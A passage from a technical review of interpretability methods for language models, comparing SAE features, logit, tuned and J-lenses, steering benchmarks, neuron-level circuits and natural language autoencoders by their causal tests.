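| Known entity, no edit | 120 |
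| Known entity, with the unknown entity's value | 280 |
| Unknown entity, no edit | 299 |
| Unknown entity, with the known entity's value | 287 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer edited | 249 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer edited and direction restored | 262 |

The natural contrast is 179 abstentions (299 − 120). Installing the direction's value adds 160 abstentions, or 0.89 of the contrast, while removing it eliminates 12, or 0.07. The earlier edit reduces abstentions by 50, and restoring the direction recovers 13 of them, a rescue of 0.26. Llama abstains nearly as often without the direction's value, even though installing it is almost enough to make Llama abstain.

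### Why use needs two tests

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, a and b, which are both 1 on the target input and 0 on the comparison input. If they are redundant, either one is enough, and y = max(a, b). If they are jointly required, y = min(a, b). Let the earlier edit set both to 0. Testing a alone gives these results:

| Test | Redundant | Jointly required |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 1 | 0 |
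| Removal | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue | 1 | 0 |

If components a and b are redundant, removing a has no effect because b still produces the behaviour. Rescue, which restores a after an edit has disabled both, can detect a's contribution because b is no longer active. If the behaviour requires both components, removing a abolishes it, but restoring a cannot bring it back while b is still 0.

The model uses a in both cases, so Che and Li take the larger of the two fractions. A low use strength still doesn't rule out use, because removal and rescue can both underestimate the feature's role if later components compensate for an edit.

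### The entity features

Che and Li's main audit covers two SAE features that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. In Gemma 2 2B, one fires more on entities known to the model and the other on unknown entities. Che and Li confirmed this association in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745 on 800 held-out entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

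The steering vector is about twice as long as the activation it modifies. At the entity's last token, it raises the feature's median reading from 4.8 to 117.8. Che and Li then set the feature to chosen values at only that token in 400 new questions.

| Feature value | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited (highest reading 31.7) | 37.0 |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5 |
| 117.8, the value reached by steering | 49.0 |

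The rise at the natural value is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Only the value far outside the natural range clearly changes the behaviour.

The number of edited tokens also matters. At the same value of 117.8, editing one token raised abstention by 12 points, while editing every token from the entity to the end of the prompt raised it by 46 points. Che and Li tested natural values only at the entity token, so natural values might have a larger effect if applied to every token in that range.

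One test of the known-entity feature used pairs of questions that name the same thing in two ways, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the feature's value. Copying that value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while copying the whole activation at the same place raised it by 10.6 points. The activation therefore contains the information that improves accuracy, but this feature does not carry it.

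### The rest of the audit

Che and Li also tested known–unknown directions in Gemma and Llama, and 147 subject-verb agreement features that Marks and colleagues had labelled in Pythia-70M.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
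| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features, decoder update | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The results for the two entity features come from only 148 pairs and are imprecise. All four intervals include zero, but they reach as high as 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity feature and 0.39 for removing the known-entity feature. The audit makes it unlikely that either feature accounts for most of the contrast, but one of them might account for a third. Che and Li did not run rescue on these features, so redundancy could also be masking some of the model's use of them.

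The Gemma direction fits joint dependence because removal has a large effect, while installation and rescue have small ones. Llama's high installation and low removal scores suggest redundancy, but redundancy alone would also predict a high rescue score. Llama's rescue score is only 0.26, which suggests that the earlier edit also disrupts abstention in ways that restoring this direction can't repair.

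The agreement features come closest to passing all the tests. The behaviour here is the singular verb's lead over the plural one, and the natural contrast is 7.32 logits. Che and Li built 232 pairs of new test sentences from 58 groups of new nouns, because 113 of the 120 rows in the released test set repeated training content. Editing random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates changed the lead by only 0.28 to 0.65 logits, although the agreement edits were only about twice as large as these random edits.

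The comparison is uneven because it sets 147 agreement features across six layers against one entity feature at one layer. Marks and colleagues also selected features with a large estimated effect on the output, while Ferrando and colleagues selected features whose firing best separated known from unknown entities. The better result for the agreement features is therefore some evidence for choosing features by their effect, though it comes from one very small model.

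Che and Li used a refusal direction as a positive control. Setting it to its average value for refusals, at a single token, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts, so their method can detect an effect at natural values. Setting it to its average for ordinary answers at the same place lowered refusals by only 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. So if removing a direction at one token has little effect, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it, and this applies to the Llama result too.

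### How a value is written back

The table has two rows for the agreement features because there are two ways to write the same requested values into an activation. The decoder update adds the required change along each decoder direction:

h ← h + Σ (aᵢ* − aᵢ)dᵢ,

where aᵢ is the feature's current value and aᵢ* the requested one. Running the SAE's encoder on the result need not return aᵢ*, because changing one feature can affect the encoder's readings of others. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to h that makes every reading match its requested value to within 0.001.

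The encoder-constrained update matched the requested values far more closely than the decoder update but reproduced the behaviour less well. Later layers receive the residual stream, not the encoder's readings, so matching those readings more closely need not bring the activation closer to what later layers normally receive. With installation, both updates made the model prefer the right verb on about 99% of pairs, so this measure did not distinguish them. The average error in the verb's lead was 0.60 logits with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained one.

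The update rule also makes it less likely that the edit to the unknown-entity feature had little effect simply because it was too small. The feature's encoder and decoder directions have an inner product of about 0.28, so raising the reading by 1 requires a step of about 3.5 along the decoder direction. Raising it from 4.8 to 15.5 therefore moves the activation by about 38, whereas the same change in the SAE's own reconstruction would account for a step of at most 15.5.

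### Labels that describe when a feature fires

Researchers usually label an SAE feature from the text that activates it most and then check the label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, instead test a grid of conditions, varying the strength and steering with a single feature, several features together or a random direction.

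One feature in Qwen3-1.7B activates on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The feature was steered while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers at each steering strength.

| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Raising the feature removed disclaimers, which suggests that it does not simply promote them. At +500, the model often wrote about contemplation and introspection instead. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

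A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives a cleaner example. Steering it at a coefficient of −200 cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised answers written as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as before. The label "self-disclaimer" correctly describes when the feature fires, but nobody would predict this effect from it. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other clean switches. This doesn't show that they are rare, because, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain, steering strong enough to change Qwen's style already makes its text repetitive.

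Steering several features together can reveal effects that don't appear when each is steered alone. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at −500 left answers to unrelated requests, such as recipes, intact. Suppressing all three together replaced content with placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activation equally did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features did it in none of 360. The type of damage therefore depends on which directions are suppressed as well as on the size of the edit.

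By Che and Li's definitions, all these results concern control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scaled their coefficients to the length of the activation vector, about 1,577 in Qwen, rather than to the values the features normally take, so the placeholder text is weak evidence that Qwen relies on these three features when it writes a recipe.

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, also give each feature in Llama-3.1-8B two scores, one for how well it indicates a linguistic property and one for how well changing it adds or removes that property in the output. A feature for plural nouns scored 99.4 out of 100 as an indicator. For the second score, they set each feature to 0 or 10. A value of 10 may be ordinary for one feature and extreme for another, so this score doesn't measure the effect of a feature's natural values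 either.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which other passages would activate it. For steering, a separate judge rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

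Kendall's τ between the SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering was 0.298. This is roughly the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. For SAEs with 520 or 820 active features, it was slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

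A weak relationship between the two scores makes sense because the interpretability score measures how predictably a feature fires, which is a form of association, while the steering score measures control over the model's output.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. After selection, the correlation with interpretability was about zero. Their overview describes this correlation as between interpretability and the gain from selection. If so, more interpretable SAEs gained no more than others, but they could still have steered better overall.

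### Which J-space results use natural values

The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* came three months before Che and Li's standard. The verdicts below come from analyzing the published procedures, and neither team reported them.

| J-space experiment | Values written | Natural values? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" plans between two prompts | Those from the other prompt | Yes, apparently |
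| Clamping the J-space while swapping the remainder | Those from the unmodified run | Yes, for the clamped coordinates |
| Swapping two concepts at normal strength | Each concept gets the other's amount | Plausible but unchecked |
| Swapping two concepts at double strength | Beyond either original amount | Probably not |
| Injecting a concept into the user's message | Whatever strength worked best | Not by design |
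| Comparing equal-sized edits for verbal report | Rescaled to the same length | Not by design |
| Ablating J-lens vectors | Zero | Unchecked |

Exchanging the plans comes closest to Che and Li's interchange test. It removes one plan and installs the other, and the choice flipped in both directions. However, the published example covers only one pair of prompts.

The clamp works much like downstream rescue. On questions with an unspoken step, it reduced the success rate of swapping the remainder from 28% to 6%, reversing 0.79 (22/28) of the effect. By this standard, this is the best evidence of use. The 0.79 isn't directly comparable with Che and Li's rescue scores, because the clamp acts at every layer and position and the measure counts new answers rather than returns to the original answer.

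An ordinary swap sets the "ant" feature to the strength the "spider" feature had in a sentence about spiders, which may be higher or lower than the strength "ant" has in a sentence about ants. Even so, swaps that succeed at normal strength are better evidence of how the model ordinarily computes than those that succeed only at double strength.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran another experiment on Opus 4.5, using the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They averaged activations over prompts where an intermediate result had its true value and over prompts where it had a different value, then added the difference at its natural scale at one layer. Changing 21 flipped the answer at about 71% of the model's depth, and changing 42 flipped it at about 79%. The J-lens shows the two numbers at the same depths. The experiment supports the timing of the J-lens readout, but it doesn't isolate the effect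 of the J-space part because the edit used the whole difference between the averages.

To test sufficiency directly, a researcher would record the J-space coordinates on a prompt that implies an ant and write them into the matching prompt about a spider. The researcher would then divide the resulting change in the lead of "6" over "8" by the difference in that lead between the two unmodified prompts.

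## How the methods compare on the same measurements

Researchers usually choose their own tasks and models when they test a new method. A 70% success rate for swaps along J-lens vectors in one model is therefore weak evidence about how the J-lens compares with distributed alignment search (DAS) in another. A few studies have run several methods on the same task.

### Three lenses with the same form

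The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, needs no fitting, but as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recounts, earlier work found that its readouts favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some open models, including BLOOM and OPT. The same work proposed the tuned lens, which gives each layer a matrix Aₗ and a constant vector bₗ:

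tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗh + bₗ)).

Researchers train Aₗ and bₗ to bring this distribution as close as possible to the model's own next-token prediction. One measure of the difference is KL divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical.

The J-lens also multiplies the activation by one matrix per layer, but that matrix is an average of derivatives instead of a fit to the output.

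*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typos. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next token. The researchers read each lens at one token position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They then plotted the share of concepts recovered against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens always ranking the concept first would score 1.

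The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step questions and associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes.

On one multi-step question, for example, the J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" from earlier to later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked the answer, "red", first from 38% of the depth onwards.

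Counting a success at any layer favors a lens whose readout changes from layer to layer. With k = 1 and 25 layers, a lens with a different top token at every layer has 25 chances to succeed, while one with the same top token throughout has only one. This may exaggerate the tuned lens's deficit. It is less likely to explain the J-lens's lead over the logit lens, whose readouts also change between layers.

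### Why the best predictor exposes the fewest steps

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token distribution, and on this measure the order reverses. The tuned lens matched Sonnet 4.5's distribution best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

One reason is that the tuned lens is trained only on the next token. On the rhyme prompts, the researchers read the lenses at a position where the next token was a line break. Outputting the planned rhyme there would have raised the tuned lens's loss. The J-lens also includes effects on later positions, so it can detect the rhyme.

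The other reason is that the training objective rewards any correlation with the output. Suppose an activation encodes both "Mars" and that the question is about colour. In the training data, this combination usually comes just before "red" and almost never before "Mars". Ranking "red" first therefore lowers the tuned lens's loss, even if the model has not yet computed the colour at that layer. In the J-lens, averaging over contexts preserves the effect of the "Mars" direction on the word "Mars" and removes most of its effect on "red".

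In early layers the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. When they removed the constant bₗ, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts. So the tuned lens's better predictions at these depths came from bₗ, which is the same for every input but can still make a lens more accurate than noise by having it always guess common words.

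The J-lens outperforms the logit lens mostly between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, where the J-lens begins to recover intermediate concepts and the logit lens mostly doesn't. From about 62% onwards, the logit lens also finds useful concepts, and its readouts converge towards those of the J-lens. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda writes that the logit lens and the J-lens both work and that the J-lens is better.

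### Which lens finds directions that affect the answer

A lens can display the right concept even if its vector isn't the direction the model computes with, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also intervened along each lens's vectors. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as ablating the vector from either of the other lenses. When they swapped one intermediate concept for another at normal strength, J-lens swaps produced the answer for the new concept substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses in all three sizes of Claude.

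The ablation test is biased toward the J-lens because its averaging gives the most weight to directions with large, consistent effects on the output. KL divergence also counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the concept. The swap is better evidence because it succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer. Neither comparison included a direction trained with DAS or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so they rank only the lenses.

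*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* counts the prompts on which each lens revealed a suppressed token in Minerva-7B. The J-lens has a smaller lead on this measure.

| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The study concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading than for intervening. In the study's intervention, erasing the direction for a false answer made the reply worse in 3 of 25 cases.

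*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. The J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first layer and in single digits only at the last. It also predicted the answer poorly in Sonnet 4.5, so that result alone would be weak evidence against the method. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on the task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better.

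Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that their J++ lens, a later variant of the J-lens, recovers intermediate concepts more reliably than the original or the R-lens across their tests. Its learned weights mostly discard groups of activations that give poor readouts. The method also removes spurious tokens from the finished list, so some of the gain may come from this filtering rather than from better directions. Researchers now have a shared benchmark for lenses, WorkspaceBench, which mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, recommends as a guide to what a lens should be able to do.

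### Steering with dictionaries and with simpler methods

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers. The model receives ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. Another language model, GPT-4o, then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

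3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing the word "baseball" into gibberish.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best in the original comparison, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did poorly. SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts in text, where methods that use labelled examples, such as the difference of means, did better.

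Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that much of this failure came from badly labelled features. The original study relied on existing automatic labels. Their pipeline uses posts from the Stack Exchange forums, which users have already tagged with topics:

1. Treat each SAE feature as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature fires on more than a chosen share of a post's tokens.
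2. Score how well each feature's predictions match each tag, and ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Discard features with a low output score, an estimate of how well a feature can steer.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They tested the pairs in Gemma-2-9B by holding each feature at a fixed value while the model answered 20 instructions. The SAEs came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only small additions to the weights, but did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

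The improved score measures something narrower than the original score. AxBench starts with a concept and requires a feature for it, whereas this pipeline starts with all the features and tags and keeps the pairs that match best. The improved score shows that some SAE features steer well when labelled correctly, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, using held-out answers to score it, while the original study used one setting for all features.

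Jørgensen and Hansen's results also weaken the case for very sparse SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues had found the closest link between interpretability and steering in SAEs with few active features, but Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that both sparse and less sparse SAEs can be used for steering.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a small advantage for sparse features in a narrower test. The task was to write at each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering to creating. The method, which adjusts a sparse representation of the model's attention queries by gradient ascent, had the highest AxBench score on five levels. On "Understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a dense version and 0.752 for adding a difference of means, so most of the improvement over the difference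 of means did not require sparsity. On "Evaluate" the margin was only 0.01.

### Probing with SAE features

An SAE might help a probe by supplying ready-made concepts, especially when labels are scarce or noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this. Probes on SAE features beat ordinary probes on some datasets. But when the researchers picked the best method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the ordinary options brought no consistent improvement.

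SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, later adopted a version of this experiment. This version trains a probe on only k of an SAE's features and averages the accuracy over 113 datasets, whereas the benchmark's older probing test uses five datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines how far SAEBench scores can be trusted. One check ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 65,000 features.

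| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
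| Damaging one probe and sparing others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must be for a researcher to be 95% confident that the difference is not noise. For the final test, this gap is nearly as large as the score itself.

The last two tests failed in a more basic way. With 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. On artificial data, where the true features are known, better SAEs tended to score lower on removing spurious correlations when the test ablated many features. Both tests are based on SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues used to remove gender from a classifier. In SHIFT, people judged which features to remove, whereas the benchmark selects them automatically, so the failure doesn't overturn their result.

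Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, training each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant changed with each random start. This gives some reason to doubt published claims that a new SAE design beats a similar one by a small margin, especially when they rest on a single training run. The gaps between SAEs and supervised methods are larger and don't depend on such small differences.

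### Locating a known variable

In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary, built as a reference point from the same activations, on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. The task's important attributes are known, such as which name appears twice and which comes first, so they could use labelled prompts to compute a direction for each value of each attribute. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, but editing those features controlled the model less well than editing the supervised ones. In some cases, the SAE had no feature for an attribute that mattered for the answer because another attribute had a slightly larger magnitude, as one would expect from training on reconstruction alone.

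The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) extends the comparison to four tasks and five models. Its first track tests how well methods find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. Its second track tests how well they find where the model stores a particular variable, and scores each method by the accuracy of interchange interventions on the features it selects. DAS did best on the second track, and SAE features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector.

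As in RAVEL, DAS had an advantage here because its training objective is nearly identical to the benchmark's score. It is also given the hypothesis in advance, as the supervised dictionary was, while an SAE learns its features without it. These results are a good reason to use DAS when a researcher already has a variable in mind, but they provide much less evidence about how to find variables that nobody has thought of.

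### Neurons as an alternative to dictionaries

Dictionaries and lenses are both based on the assumption that individual neurons are the wrong units. One reason for this assumption was that Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE features to account for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B and made two changes.

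First, Arora and colleagues treated the activations inside the MLP, just before the final matrix multiplication, as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Each inner neuron contributes its activation times a fixed output vector, which usually has thousands of nonzero entries, so a computation that involves one inner neuron will look as if it involves thousands of output entries. The switch to inner neurons by itself made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

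Second, they estimated each neuron's effect with a new method, RelP, which takes one backward pass. The averaged slopes that Marks and colleagues used took ten here. RelP treats some nonlinear parts of the model, such as attention patterns and the normalisation scale, as constants during the backward pass. It also updates the ranking in the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where it was the best method of this kind.

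With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average values left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact, and replacing the circuit's own values with averages removed nearly all of that preference. These circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features, and they need no error terms because neurons are part of the model, not an approximation of it. Arora and colleagues found further support in two Gemma 2 models. In another task, the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and steering them changed the answer.

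Two groups made the case for neurons in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an old image model, came from flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

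The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, and the 92.2% covers only the neurons in the chosen blocks.

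They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this was an easy test because the alternatives were random passages. The judge could also use the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A simulation test is more informative about a neuron's role, because the description has to be right in the places where the neuron affects the output. The researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

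inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with the same measurement on 23 open models. The author kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
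| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons required fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. Large models therefore look cleaner only if one counts the share of neurons rather than the number. I think the number matters more to someone who wants to follow a computation by reading its parts, and 286,000 neurons per token is far too many to read.

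The gap between 200 neurons and 286,000 comes mostly from differences between the two tests. The agreement circuit only has to preserve the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, with every other neuron held at its average value. The whole-model test sets the other neurons to zero and requires the remaining ones to preserve the entire prediction. A behaviour can depend on few neurons even if the model needs many more to predict text in general.

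The reply also questions the choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one MLP block that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When that block is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

### Reading neurons by what they add

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore used the J-lens to read each neuron's output vector. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the writer of John's Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

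In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These results depend partly on the J-lens, which can describe vectors only with single tokens. If a neuron's output vector also carried something that no single token expresses, the J-lens would miss it, and the neuron would look simpler than it is. The experiments that switch neurons off or move their outputs are a useful check because they measure effects on the model directly.

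In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with trained methods. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions and J-lens readouts. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Labels therefore still help with detection, as they did in AxBench, but the disadvantage of working without them has largely gone in steering.

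### Descriptions in ordinary language

Lenses limit a researcher to reading single tokens, and neurons to reading one unit at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed these limits in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by using two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

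A description can express relations that a list of tokens can't, such as who bit whom. But its content is less constrained than the J-lens's scores, which a fixed formula determines. Training rewards a description for helping the second model rebuild the activation, and a partly false description can do that if it evokes the right concepts. As with a probe, a researcher would still have to intervene to learn whether the model under study uses what the description names.

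The table compares the methods. The tests in the last column use different models and vary in difficulty, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | What training optimises | What it can name | Strongest causal test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | One small fit per concept | Accuracy on the labels | The labelled concept | Repeatedly removing parity from small networks cost 78–98% of accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases |
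| SAE | None for training | A large dictionary for each layer | Reconstruction from few features | Whatever people can recognise in a feature | Agreement features in Pythia-70M: removal 0.95, rescue 0.88 |
| DAS | Input pairs and a hypothesis | Training through the model for each variable | Predicted answers after swaps | Variables in the hypothesis | A direction for name order in GPT-2 small changed 75% of answers, and 63% without its disconnected part |
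| Logit lens | None | None | Nothing | Single tokens | Swaps, less successful than with the J-lens |
| Tuned lens | None | One small map per layer | Match to the next-token prediction | Single tokens | Swaps, less successful than with the J-lens |
| J-lens | None | d backward passes per prompt, once per model | Nothing; it averages derivatives | Single tokens | Clamping J-space coordinates cut the success of swapping the remainder from 28% to 6% |
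| Single neurons | None | One backward pass per input with RelP | Nothing beyond the model's own training | Whatever people or AI agents can describe | About 200 neurons were nearly sufficient, and nearly necessary, for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Natural language autoencoder | None | Reinforcement learning on two language models | Reconstruction through text | Anything a sentence can express | None in these comparisons |
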